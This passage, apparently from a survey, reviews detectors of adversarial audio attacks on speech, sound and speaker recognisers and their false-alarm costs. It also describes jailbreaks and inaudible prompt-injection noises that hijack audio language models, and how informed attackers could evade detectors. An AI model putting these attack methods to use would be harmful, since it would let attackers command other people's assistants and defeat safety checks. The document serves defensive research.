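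Their system computes a wavelet spectrogram, smooths it and divides it into zones. An image-processing method called SURF (speeded-up robust features) then summarises each zone in 64 numbers. The system groups these summaries into clusters, describes each summary by its distances from the cluster centres, and passes the result to the SVM.

The table compares this system with two deep networks and a plain SVM, all using wavelet spectrograms. ESC-10 has 400 recordings in 10 classes, and ESC-50 has 2,000 in 50 classes. The last two columns give the share of adversarial examples that fooled each classifier. The researchers designed the Carlini–Wagner examples to fool the deep networks and the evasion examples to fool SVMs.

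| Collection | Classifier | Accuracy on clean sounds | Fooled by Carlini–Wagner | Fooled by evasion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-10 | GoogLeNet | 83.2% | 95.4% | 49.7% |
| | AlexNet | 82.9% | 94.9% | 48.0% |
| | Plain SVM | 70.5% | 64.4% | 92.9% |
| | Wavelet system | 79.1% | 53.2% | 61.8% |
| ESC-50 | GoogLeNet | 71.2% | 95.7% | 51.4% |
| | AlexNet | 66.4% | 94.1% | 49.6% |
| | Plain SVM | 55.1% | 70.1% | 90.4% |
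| | Wavelet system | 60.4% | 49.3% | 58.2% |

Every classifier did worst against the attack designed for its own type. The wavelet system resisted the evasion attack much better than the plain SVM, but the attack still fooled it about 60% of the time. The Carlini–Wagner examples used to test the wavelet system were crafted against the deep networks, so an attacker who optimised against the wavelet system directly might do better.

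The fooling rates also seem to include recordings that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. On ESC-50, the wavelet system misclassified 39.6% of clean recordings, so the transferred attack added only about ten percentage points. On ESC-10, the same attack raised the error rate from 20.9% to 53.2%.

Given these accuracy figures, comparing several sound classifiers, as MVP-EARS does with speech recognisers, would probably cause many false alarms. If GoogLeNet and AlexNet made unrelated errors on ESC-10, they would disagree on about 31% of clean recordings. Their errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure. By comparison, MVP-EARS with three auxiliary recognisers flagged well under 1% of clean speech.

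### Detecting altered spectrograms by their eigenvalues

The same researchers then built a detector for sound classifiers in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks and Characterization of Adversarial Subspace* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2019). The paper introduced the use of chordal distance, which they later used in their class-conditional defence GAN.

They compare two spectrograms, M₁ and M₂, through their generalised eigenvalues. These are the numbers λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies

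M₁v = λM₂v

If the two spectrograms are identical and invertible, every eigenvalue λ is 1. The researchers compared each clean spectrogram with an attacked copy and used chordal distance to measure how far the eigenvalues moved. They then calculated γ, the adjustment to that distance required to satisfy an inequality for small perturbations. The average γ was between 6 and 12 for the eight attacks they tried, but 0.5 for random noise.

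The size of γ is puzzling. The paper says γ should be very small, but an adjustment of 6 to 12 is far larger than the chordal distance it adjusts, which can't exceed 1 for real eigenvalues. The gap between attacks and noise may still be useful, but it is hard to explain by distance alone.

A defender can't compute this distance because it requires the original recording. The detector therefore uses logistic regression, a simple classifier, to learn the difference between the eigenvalues of clean and adversarial spectrograms. It trains on generalised eigenvalues from pairs of spectrograms in the same class. For a new recording, the paper describes computing eigenvalues from its spectrogram alone but doesn't specify what replaces the second spectrogram in the pair, so anyone building the detector would have to decide.

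The researchers tested the detector on ESC-10, ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 city sounds. The table gives the average AUC for the detector and for local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an older method that compares a network's response to an input with its responses to similar inputs.

| Attack | Classifier attacked | Eigenvalue detector | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | Convolutional network | 0.841 | 0.793 |
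| Basic iterative, stops at first success | Convolutional network | 0.965 | 0.931 |
| Basic iterative, fixed number of steps | Convolutional network | 0.953 | 0.947 |
| Saliency map | Convolutional network | 0.944 | 0.917 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Convolutional network | 0.900 | 0.753 |
| Another optimisation attack | Convolutional network | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| Evasion | SVM | 0.752 | 0.710 |
| Label flipping | SVM | 0.712 | 0.712 |

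The eigenvalue detector did better than LID against six of the eight attacks, with the largest gain against Carlini–Wagner. The label-flipping result is hard to interpret because Esmaeilpour and colleagues, in their earlier paper, describe this attack as corrupting the training labels without distorting the recordings, which would leave nothing in a recording to detect.

The attacks changed the spectrograms, not the sound waves. To fool a classifier that receives sound, an attacker would have to find a waveform that produces the altered spectrogram, and an exact match may not exist. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also trained the detector on examples of the same attacks it had to detect. They report no attack on the detector, but an attacker could probably build one by adding the detector's output to the loss, because the eigenvalues it uses usually change smoothly with the spectrogram.

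### Resynthesising a speaker's voice

Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, use a change in score to protect speaker verification. The verifier first scores the recording as usual. The detector then reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram, has a vocoder turn this back into sound, and asks the verifier to score the new version. If s is the first score and s′ the second, the detector raises an alarm when

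|s − s′| > τ

The defender chooses the threshold τ from genuine recordings alone, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

Suppose the verifier accepts scores above 0.4. A genuine speaker scores 0.65 before resynthesis and 0.63 after it, a change of 0.02. An impostor who would normally score 0.2 uses a perturbation to reach 0.7, and resynthesis lowers this to 0.45. The verifier would still accept the impostor, but the change of 0.25 exposes the attack.

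The experiments used 37,720 pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews and other online speech. The attacker used the verifier's gradient and could change each sample by at most 5, 10, 15 or 20, apparently on the 16-bit scale. The attack raised the equal error rate from 2.9% to 74.0% with a limit of 5, and to 99.3% with a limit of 20. Rates above 50% are possible because the attack made impostors score higher than genuine speakers.

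Resynthesis did not repair the recordings well enough. It cut the error rate to 30.4% with the smallest limit, but only to 87.6% with the largest. But the change in score was a good sign of an attack, with an AUC between 0.965 and 0.999. The table shows the share of attacks the detector caught at different false-alarm rates.

| Genuine recordings flagged | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 15 | Limit 20 |
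|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.3% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 81.6% | 94.8% | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| 0.5% | 78.2% | 93.3% | 96.8% | 98.3% |
| 0.1% | 68.6% | 88.6% | 93.9% | 96.0% |

Larger perturbations were easier to detect, probably because they pushed the score further from its natural value, leaving more for resynthesis to undo. The attack ran for a fixed number of steps, even after the verifier had accepted the impostor. An attacker who stopped just above the acceptance threshold might change the score less and be harder to catch, even without attacking the vocoder.

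The vocoder also has to reproduce genuine voices accurately. Wu and colleagues tried the Griffin–Lim algorithm, which rebuilds sound without a trained network. It changed the scores of genuine recordings more than the neural vocoder did, so the threshold had to be higher. At a false-alarm rate of 1% and a limit of 5, Griffin–Lim caught 56.1% of attacks, compared with 81.6% for the neural vocoder. A neural vocoder trained on a different collection of speech caught 70.2%. The researchers consider this vocoder's results very close to the original's, which is true for the largest perturbations but less so for the smallest.

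At a threshold that flagged 1% of genuine recordings, the detector flagged 0.97% of recordings with ordinary random noise, so it does not simply respond to noise.

Wu and colleagues left attackers who know about the detector to future work. Such an attacker could compute gradients through the vocoder and raise both scores together, keeping the difference between them small. The comparison of generative defences by Joshi, Villalba and colleagues suggests this could work, because an attack using exact gradients through the same type of vocoder made their verifier no better than guessing. However, that attack only had to fool the verifier after resynthesis. An attack on the detector would also have to control the score before resynthesis.

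### Using several distortions in FraudWhistler

In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) did test their detector against an informed attacker. The detector makes several distorted copies of a recording, runs the speaker-recognition system on each, and summarises how much the outputs vary. A one-class SVM, which learns what normal inputs look like, then flags suspicious recordings. The speaker-recognition system needs no retraining.

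Wang and colleagues chose the distortions by testing 15 of them, first against an ordinary attack and then against one adapted to each distortion. The adapted attack, like the adaptive attack on WaveGuard, had one loss term for the recording and one for its distorted copy, but its target was a speaker's identity instead of a text. It used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for distortions with no usable gradient and expectation over transformation (EOT) for random ones.

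The researchers measured how much each distortion lowered the similarity scores of attacked and clean recordings. The gap is the attacked recording's drop minus the clean one's. Similarity runs from −1 to 1, so a gap of 0.6 makes the two easy to tell apart, while a negative gap means the attacked recording's score fell less. The table gives the results for the six distortions they chose and six of those they rejected. Extra time is a multiple of the system's normal running time.

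| Distortion | Gap, ordinary attack | Gap, adapted attack | Extra time | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding noise | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.006 | Yes |
| Compression with a codec | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Quantisation | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Adding reverberation | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.113 | Yes |
| Dropping frequencies | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.224 | Yes |
| Dropping pieces of audio | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.031 | Yes |
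| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 | 0.007 | No |
| Shifting the pitch | 0.42 | −0.06 | 36.3 | No |
| Resampling | 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.036 | No |
| Filtering | 0.18 | −0.16 | 0.031 | No |
| Griffin–Lim | 0.40 | 0.48 | 295 | No |
| Linear predictive coding | 0.17 | 0.16 | 16.1 | No |

Smoothing worked better against the ordinary attack than dropping frequencies or pieces of audio did. Against the adapted attack, however, smoothing was counterproductive because it affected clean recordings more than attacked ones.

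Wang and colleagues write that every distortion except added noise lost much of its effect under the adapted attack, but in their figures the gap for linear predictive coding hardly changed and the gap for Griffin–Lim grew. The approximate gradient for Griffin–Lim was therefore probably poor, as a simple BPDA approximation had been for WaveGuard's mel inversion. They also used BPDA for quantisation and the codec, so a better attack might reduce those gaps further.

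The finished detector was 98.7% accurate on adversarial examples from five attack methods, but it lowered performance on genuine recordings by 6.1%. The tests covered different recording devices and attacks played through the air. The detector's accuracy averaged 96.7% across three speaker models.

Against an attacker who knew the detector's design, parameters and noise source, accuracy fell to 84% in the worst case. If this figure counts only adversarial recordings, about one attack in six went undetected. Most earlier detectors did much worse against informed attackers. Using six distortions at once probably helped, since a perturbation has to survive all of them. However, the result comes from the detector's designers, and nobody has yet published an independent attack on it comparable to the one that broke the temporal-dependency check.

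### Learning to recognise a perturbation

A detector can also look for the perturbation itself, without using the protected system's output. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) use a denoiser to estimate the clean recording, work out the perturbation from the difference between that estimate and the input, and use a neural network to classify whether it came from an attack.

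The detector had an AUC of 0.982 and an equal error rate of 6.3% on 8,788 attacked and 5,669 clean recordings. All of these attacks targeted one speaker model. With four attack types aimed at four different models, the AUC was 0.961 and the equal error rate was 8.9%.

The obvious risk is that such a detector only recognises the attacks it learned from. Joshi and colleagues therefore trained four more detectors, leaving one type of attack out each time:

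| Attack left out of training | AUC on that attack | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.916 | 14.7% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.983 | 4.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, limit on total size | 0.956 | 9.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, limit per sample | 0.980 | 5.1% |

The researchers report that unknown attacks reduce performance by no more than 0.03. They appear to be comparing the original AUC of 0.982 with the 0.953 scored on a test set that mixed the unseen Carlini–Wagner attack with familiar ones. On the unseen attack alone, the AUC was only 0.916. Carlini–Wagner is designed to make the perturbation as small as possible, which may be why a detector needs examples of it. All the attacks were computed against the speaker models alone, so none was designed to hide the perturbation from the detector.

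*NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) describes another detector, which uses the outputs of neurons inside the protected network. It adds slight random noise to the input and measures how much those outputs change, on the principle that adversarial examples lie close to a decision boundary and are easily disturbed. The method doesn't need transcripts, and Pu and colleagues report close to 100% accuracy in most of their detection experiments on image and speaker recognition.

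The total change alone was not enough to separate clean from adversarial inputs, because their values overlapped. Pu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the changes, using adversarial examples made in advance. This makes the classifier dependent on the attacks that produced those examples, although the random noise is independent of any attack. An informed attacker could try to move an adversarial example further from the decision boundary, which would make it more stable but probably require a larger perturbation.

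### Recovering the right label

Detection may not be enough if a system must identify the original sound. For classifiers, *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) proposes attacking the adversarial example again. Once a detector has flagged an input, the method follows the gradient that lowers the classifier's confidence in its current label, and stops when the label changes. If the first attack moved the input just across a decision boundary, the second should move it back.

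Suppose an attack alters a recording of "yes" just enough for the classifier to label it "no". The nearest decision boundary is then likely to be the one with "yes", so a small push away from "no" restores the right label. The method needs no training or special audio processing, and Morimoto and colleagues tested it on images and speech.

They acknowledge that the repair struggles with some black-box attacks, which can leave an example far from the boundary, and with targeted attacks that choose a label the classifier originally considered unlikely. An informed attacker might exploit this by placing the example close to a third label, such as "stop", so that the repair gives another wrong answer. The method also suits a short list of labels much better than speech transcription, where an altered sentence has very many neighbouring sentences.

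### Compression in front of an audio language model

Besides causing wrong transcripts, attacks on audio language models can jailbreak them, making them give answers that their developers trained them to refuse. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) attacked models that follow spoken instructions, using harmful questions in 12 categories. The attacks succeeded in 90% of cases on average when the attacker had the model's weights, and in 10% when the attack was transferred from another model. The researchers report that their countermeasures reduced these rates significantly.

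These models still have few defences. Wen, Wu and colleagues' June 2025 survey, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, lists the lack of defences specifically for jailbreaks as an open problem. *SPIRIT* (2025), which patches speech language models against jailbreaks, had appeared in May, and *SmoothGuard* (2025), which combines added noise with clustering, followed in October.

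An attacker can also target someone else's assistant. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, July 2025) describes noises that made the model Qwen2-Audio respond as if it had heard "Hey Qwen" or a request to delete calendar events. The model produced the exact target text every time it was given the noise directly. One noise also worked after the researchers played it on a laptop and recorded it with a phone, but only because they had optimised it to survive changes in timing, frequency and background noise.

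The "Hey Qwen" attack still succeeded every time when the model was told to ignore background noise. Sadasivan and colleagues then tried three ways of altering the audio. The table gives the attack's success rate for the original file and for the phone recording.

| Alteration | Original file | Phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate × 0.4, × 0.6 or × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
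| Noise reduction, 25% to 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction, 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kilobits a second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits a second | 50% | 0% |

The neural codec EnCodec stopped the attack at every setting except the highest bitrate, which preserves the most detail. Prescott and colleagues later tested EnCodec and other neural codecs on ordinary recognisers.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Sadasivan and colleagues tested the defences with the noise optimised for "Hey Qwen" and calculated success over ten random seeds for the model's answer. A result of 0% therefore means that a particular noise failed ten times, and doesn't show how many different noises would fail. The researchers also did not measure how EnCodec affected the model's answers to ordinary speech, an effect that matters most at low bitrates.

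The researchers warn that an attacker who knows about such a defence could adapt to it. Their own experiments support this, since noise optimised without time shifts failed when they shifted it, but noise optimised with random shifts still worked. EnCodec would be harder to include in the optimisation, but an obvious starting point is SoftVQ-PGD, the attack that Prescott and colleagues built for such codecs. Nobody has reported using it to make an audio language model follow a chosen command through EnCodec.

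Comparing recognisers might also help when the model's answer is not a transcript. Before sending money, an assistant could check whether a separate recogniser's transcript of the same audio contains the request. Noise made to attack Qwen2-Audio might not produce that request in the other transcript. However, Qwen2-Audio processes sound with a version of Whisper, so another recogniser based on Whisper could share its weakness. Sadasivan and colleagues did not test such a check.

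### Reading the model's attention

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested detectors on audio that carries hidden instructions for a model. They could not use WaveGuard's character error rate on free-form answers, so they compared the scores the model gave to possible next words before and after transforming the audio. Detection had an AUC below 0.6, close to guessing, with all four transformations they tried. The researchers suggest that the transformations did not remove the perturbation and that the scores were too unstable to compare.

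Asking the model to check whether its own answer fitted the user's request worked little better. This check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless cases. Many attacks made the model refuse a request or reply that it could not hear the audio, and the model did not flag such answers as suspicious.

The best detector used attention, the weight that the model gives to each part of its input as it generates an answer. Attacked audio drew attention away from the user's request, and a simple classifier could learn this pattern. The detector had a precision of 0.98 (the share of alarms that were real attacks) and a recall of 0.93 (the share of attacks that it caught).

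When the attacker knew about the detector and disturbed the model's attention less, precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69. The detector missed 31% of attacks instead of 7%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues recommend combining attention with other signals. The detector also needs the model's internal values, which the company running the model has but a customer using it through an online service usually does not.

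## What would the published detection rates mean in use?

In everyday use, even the best published detector would probably raise many more false alarms than real ones. Researchers usually test a detector on roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless recordings, but almost all the speech a voice assistant receives is harmless. We lack reliable figures for how often attacks occur, so suppose that a company receives a million recordings and ten of them are attacks.

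### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, depends on how common attacks are:

precision = A·d / (A·d + H·f)

where A is the number of attacks, d is the share of them that the detector catches, H is the number of harmless recordings, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless recordings that the detector flags.

The best version of MVP-EARS, which compares the transcripts of four recognisers, caught 99.79% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.04% of clean recordings. If ten in a million recordings were attacks, it would catch about ten attacks and flag about 400 harmless recordings, so only 2.4% of its alarms would be real. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, where half the recordings were attacks, 99.96% of its alarms were real.

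Most other settings and detectors would do far worse. With a single auxiliary recogniser and a simple threshold, MVP-EARS flagged 3.92% to 4.75% of clean recordings. The diffusion-based detector of Kühne and colleagues transcribes each recording before and after purification, and raises an alarm if the character error rate between the transcripts is above 57%. It caught 94% to 98% of attacks but also flagged 19% to 24% of harmless Common Voice clips. The last column of the table assumes that each detector catches all ten attacks.

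| Detector | False-alarm rate | False alarms in a million recordings | Alarms that are real, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVP-EARS, three auxiliaries | 0.04% | 400 | 2.4% |
| DistriBlock, one score | 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Temporal-dependency check | 3% | 30,000 | 0.03% |
| MVP-EARS, Amazon only, simple threshold | 3.92% | 39,200 | 0.03% |
| Diffusion detector | 19% to 24% | 190,000 to 240,000 | 0.005% |

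Kühne and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a set in which half the sentences were attacks. Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a threshold when attacks are rare. With ten attacks in a million recordings, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate, compared with 99.96% for the best version of MVP-EARS.

Published precision figures have the same problem. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) reports that its detector caught 93.5% of attacks with a precision of 91.8%. If half the test recordings were attacks, its false-alarm rate was about 8.4%. Among the million recordings, the detector would catch about nine attacks and raise about 84,000 false alarms.

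Security researchers call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that it made network intrusion detection software look better than it was, as Erbacher recounts in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) still lists it among the field's common pitfalls. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), the developers of a detector for malicious computer commands say they made this mistake themselves. When they ran the detector on live data from many clients, it raised far more false alarms than they had expected.

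A detector with low precision can still be useful. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) compares precision with the share of attacks in the data. In this example, one recording in 100,000 is an attack, but about one in 41 of the recordings MVP-EARS flags is an attack, so a flagged recording is roughly 2,400 times as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. The detector flags 40 harmless recordings for every attack it catches, which is worthwhile if an attack does more than 40 times as much harm as a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, an attack would have to do more than 4,000 times as much harm.

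### How uncertain the rates are

The false-alarm rate of 0.04% is based on one wrongly flagged recording out of 2,400. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001% to 0.23%. A test of this size would have a 2.5% chance of finding at most one false alarm if the true rate were 0.23%, and the same chance of finding at least one if the true rate were 0.001%.

At the lower end of the interval, a million recordings would produce about ten false alarms, and half of all alarms would be real. At the upper end, they would produce about 2,300 false alarms, and only one alarm in 230 would be real.

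The published rate is also the lowest of 21 that Zeng and colleagues report for different combinations of recognisers and classifiers. With the same three auxiliary recognisers, the other two classifiers each flagged two clean recordings instead of one. Choosing the best of many results tends to make a detector look better than it is.

A defender would have to test about 300,000 harmless recordings without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.001%. Most tests are far smaller. Pizarro and colleagues used 100 harmless clips for each recogniser and reused them for every attack. On clean Italian speech, their single-score detector flagged none of the 100, but a detector that wrongly flags almost 3% of harmless clips would still get that result about one time in 20.

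### Noise, accents and silence

The clean recordings in the MVP-EARS test were all audiobook readings. A voice assistant also has to handle noise from traffic and televisions, echo, and people who change what they're saying mid-sentence.

Zeng and colleagues tested noisy speech as a stand-in for untargeted attacks. They added ordinary noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 dB, and the detector flagged over 90% of the samples, whichever auxiliary recogniser it used. This result can also be read as the false-alarm rate on very noisy speech.

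That test used the simple threshold. If the version with three auxiliaries responds to noise in the same way, and one harmless recording in a hundred is this noisy, the noisy recordings would cause about 9,000 false alarms per million recordings, compared with 400 from clean speech.

Rejecting such noisy recordings would do little harm, because the recogniser got more than 80% of the words wrong. Moderate noise could cause more trouble, because the main recogniser might still transcribe a command correctly when an auxiliary did not, and the detector would then block the command.

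Pizarro and colleagues tested less extreme background noise and room echo, which raised the word error rate (WER) of the English transformer from 3.1% to 11.9% and of the Italian recogniser from 15.7% to 31.7%. The researchers set the thresholds on clean speech and then applied them to the noisy clips. Averaged over clean and noisy speech, the false-alarm rate was about 1% for DistriBlock's single-score detector and 3% for the temporal-dependency check. Those detectors tolerated moderate noise fairly well, although the test had only 100 noisy clips per recogniser.

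A detection threshold set on clean audio can produce far more false alarms on noisy audio. *KeyBound* (2026) describes a detector for audio watermarks, hidden signals that identify where a recording came from. The researchers set its threshold on clean audio, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the rate rose to 80.3% with noise added at 10 dB. The noise had raised the scores of marked and unmarked recordings together, so a higher threshold still separated them perfectly, and an AUC would not have revealed the problem. An attack detector could fail in the same way, so a defender should measure false alarms in each setting where people will use the system.

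The diffusion detector's many false alarms probably come instead from its purifier, which damages ordinary speech. On clips of three to four seconds, the purifier lowered DeepSpeech's character-level accuracy from 86.0% to 67.3%. The transcripts of a harmless clip before and after purification could therefore differ a great deal, even though Kühne and colleagues kept only recordings that were more than 68% speech.

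Some users would also get more false alarms than others. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested a detector on one-word commands. The recogniser had correctly identified 92.7% of the harmless clips the detector passed, but only 40.4% of those it flagged. With the overall accuracy of 90.3%, these figures imply that the detector flagged about 28% of the harmless clips the recogniser got wrong and only 2% of those it got right. People whose accents a recogniser handles badly would therefore probably get more false alarms than other users. Zeng and colleagues, Pizarro and colleagues, and Kühne and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates by accent or by distance from the microphone.

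Recordings without speech could also cause false alarms. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper large-v3 invented text for 86.9% of their non-speech recordings, and the small version for 72.6%. If another recogniser correctly returned nothing, a detector that compares the two outputs would register a complete mismatch. The researchers reduced the rates to 27.3% and 14.1% by adjusting Whisper's internal values, which made it slightly less accurate on speech.

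### What each defence costs to run

A company has to run its defence on every recording it wants to protect, not only on attacks. The times in the table come from different hardware and recordings of different lengths, so they give only a rough idea of how long a defence would take.

| Defence | Extra work for each recording | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-dependency check, cut at 1/2 | Transcribing half the audio again | – |
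| MVP-EARS, one local auxiliary | One more transcription | 0.065 s of delay, on top of 8.8 s |
| WaveGuard | Altering the audio and transcribing it again | 0.001 to 0.78 s to alter it, 2.54 s to transcribe it |
| DistriBlock | Statistics on the recogniser's probabilities | About 0.02 s, on top of 0.40 s |
| Class-conditional defence GAN | 54 to 67 search steps on average | – |
| Diffusion detector | Two noising and two denoising steps, and one more transcription | 2.17 to 8.40 s in total, compared with 0.68 to 2.22 s for DeepSpeech alone |

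The small delay for MVP-EARS understates the extra computing it needs, because its two recognisers ran at the same time. The system did about twice as much work as a single recogniser would. If the second recogniser takes about 8.8 seconds per recording, as the first does, a million recordings would need roughly 100 extra days of computing on a machine like the one in the test.

Zeng and colleagues found Amazon's cloud service too slow to give an immediate answer, probably because of how Amazon manages the load on its servers. They recommend running several good recognisers locally instead, which would also avoid sending every user's recordings to other companies.

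The diffusion detector took longer to check recordings than the recordings lasted. On a computer with a consumer graphics card, it needed 2.17 seconds for clips of one to two seconds and 8.40 seconds for clips of six to seven seconds. Kühne and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the detector might be practical where computing power is limited.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues count the search steps of their class-conditional defence GAN but do not report how long the search takes. The recogniser can start only after the search finishes, so the search adds directly to the user's wait, unlike a second recogniser running in parallel.

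### What to do after an alarm

Refusing the command and asking the user to repeat it takes a few seconds and needs no staff. If false alarms occurred independently 4% of the time, only 0.16% of harmless commands would be refused twice in a row. But a user's accent or the noise in a room stays the same on the second attempt, so false alarms are not independent. Someone whose harmless commands trigger an alarm 28% of the time would be refused twice in a row about 8% of the time.

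The system could also warn the user, as Hussain and colleagues show in a diagram of WaveGuard. A warning alone doesn't help much if the attack was inaudible, because the user can't tell whether the alarm is real. The assistant could instead send the command it recognised to the user's phone and wait for approval. Approving a real request to unlock the door would take only a tap, and the user would notice a command they hadn't given.

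Having staff listen to flagged recordings is practical only if there are very few false alarms. At a minute each, 400 alarms would take one person less than seven hours, but 40,000 would take about 17 weeks of full-time work. The developers of the detector for malicious commands warn that too many false alarms can hide the real ones. Erbacher argues that analysts should study false alarms as closely as real ones. In a speech system, this could reveal that many false alarms come from the same accent or the same noisy room.

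A company can avoid many false alarms by checking only risky commands, such as those that spend money or unlock doors. Suppose these make up 1% of the million recordings and include all ten attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, the detector would raise four false alarms, and about 71% of all alarms would be real. At 4%, it would raise 400, and 2.4% of alarms would be real. Most users would never encounter the detector, and the extra computing would fall by 99%. A targeted attack could not avoid the check, because it works only if the main recogniser returns the risky command. This approach would not protect dictation or recorded phone calls, where any sentence might matter.

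### Attackers who want speech rejected

Some attackers only want to stop a system from acting on what people say. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) studies attacks that suppress part of Whisper's transcript. Earlier researchers had found a short audio clip that could make Whisper end its transcript too soon. If a detector rejects the recording, such an attacker still gets what they wanted, although the alarm tells the operator that something is wrong.

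Repairing the audio would be more useful here than rejecting it. Wong and Shen report that a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, could be an effective defence. When the detector flags a recording, the system could transcribe a filtered copy and ask the user to confirm the result.

A detector can also help this attacker. Without one, the attacker has to disturb the main recogniser enough to spoil the command, but with MVP-EARS, disturbing an auxiliary recogniser may be enough, even if the main one still transcribes every word correctly. The "comprehensive" version is probably the most vulnerable, because one low similarity score can be enough to trigger an alarm. Zeng and colleagues did not test how faint a sound could be and still block a genuine command this way.
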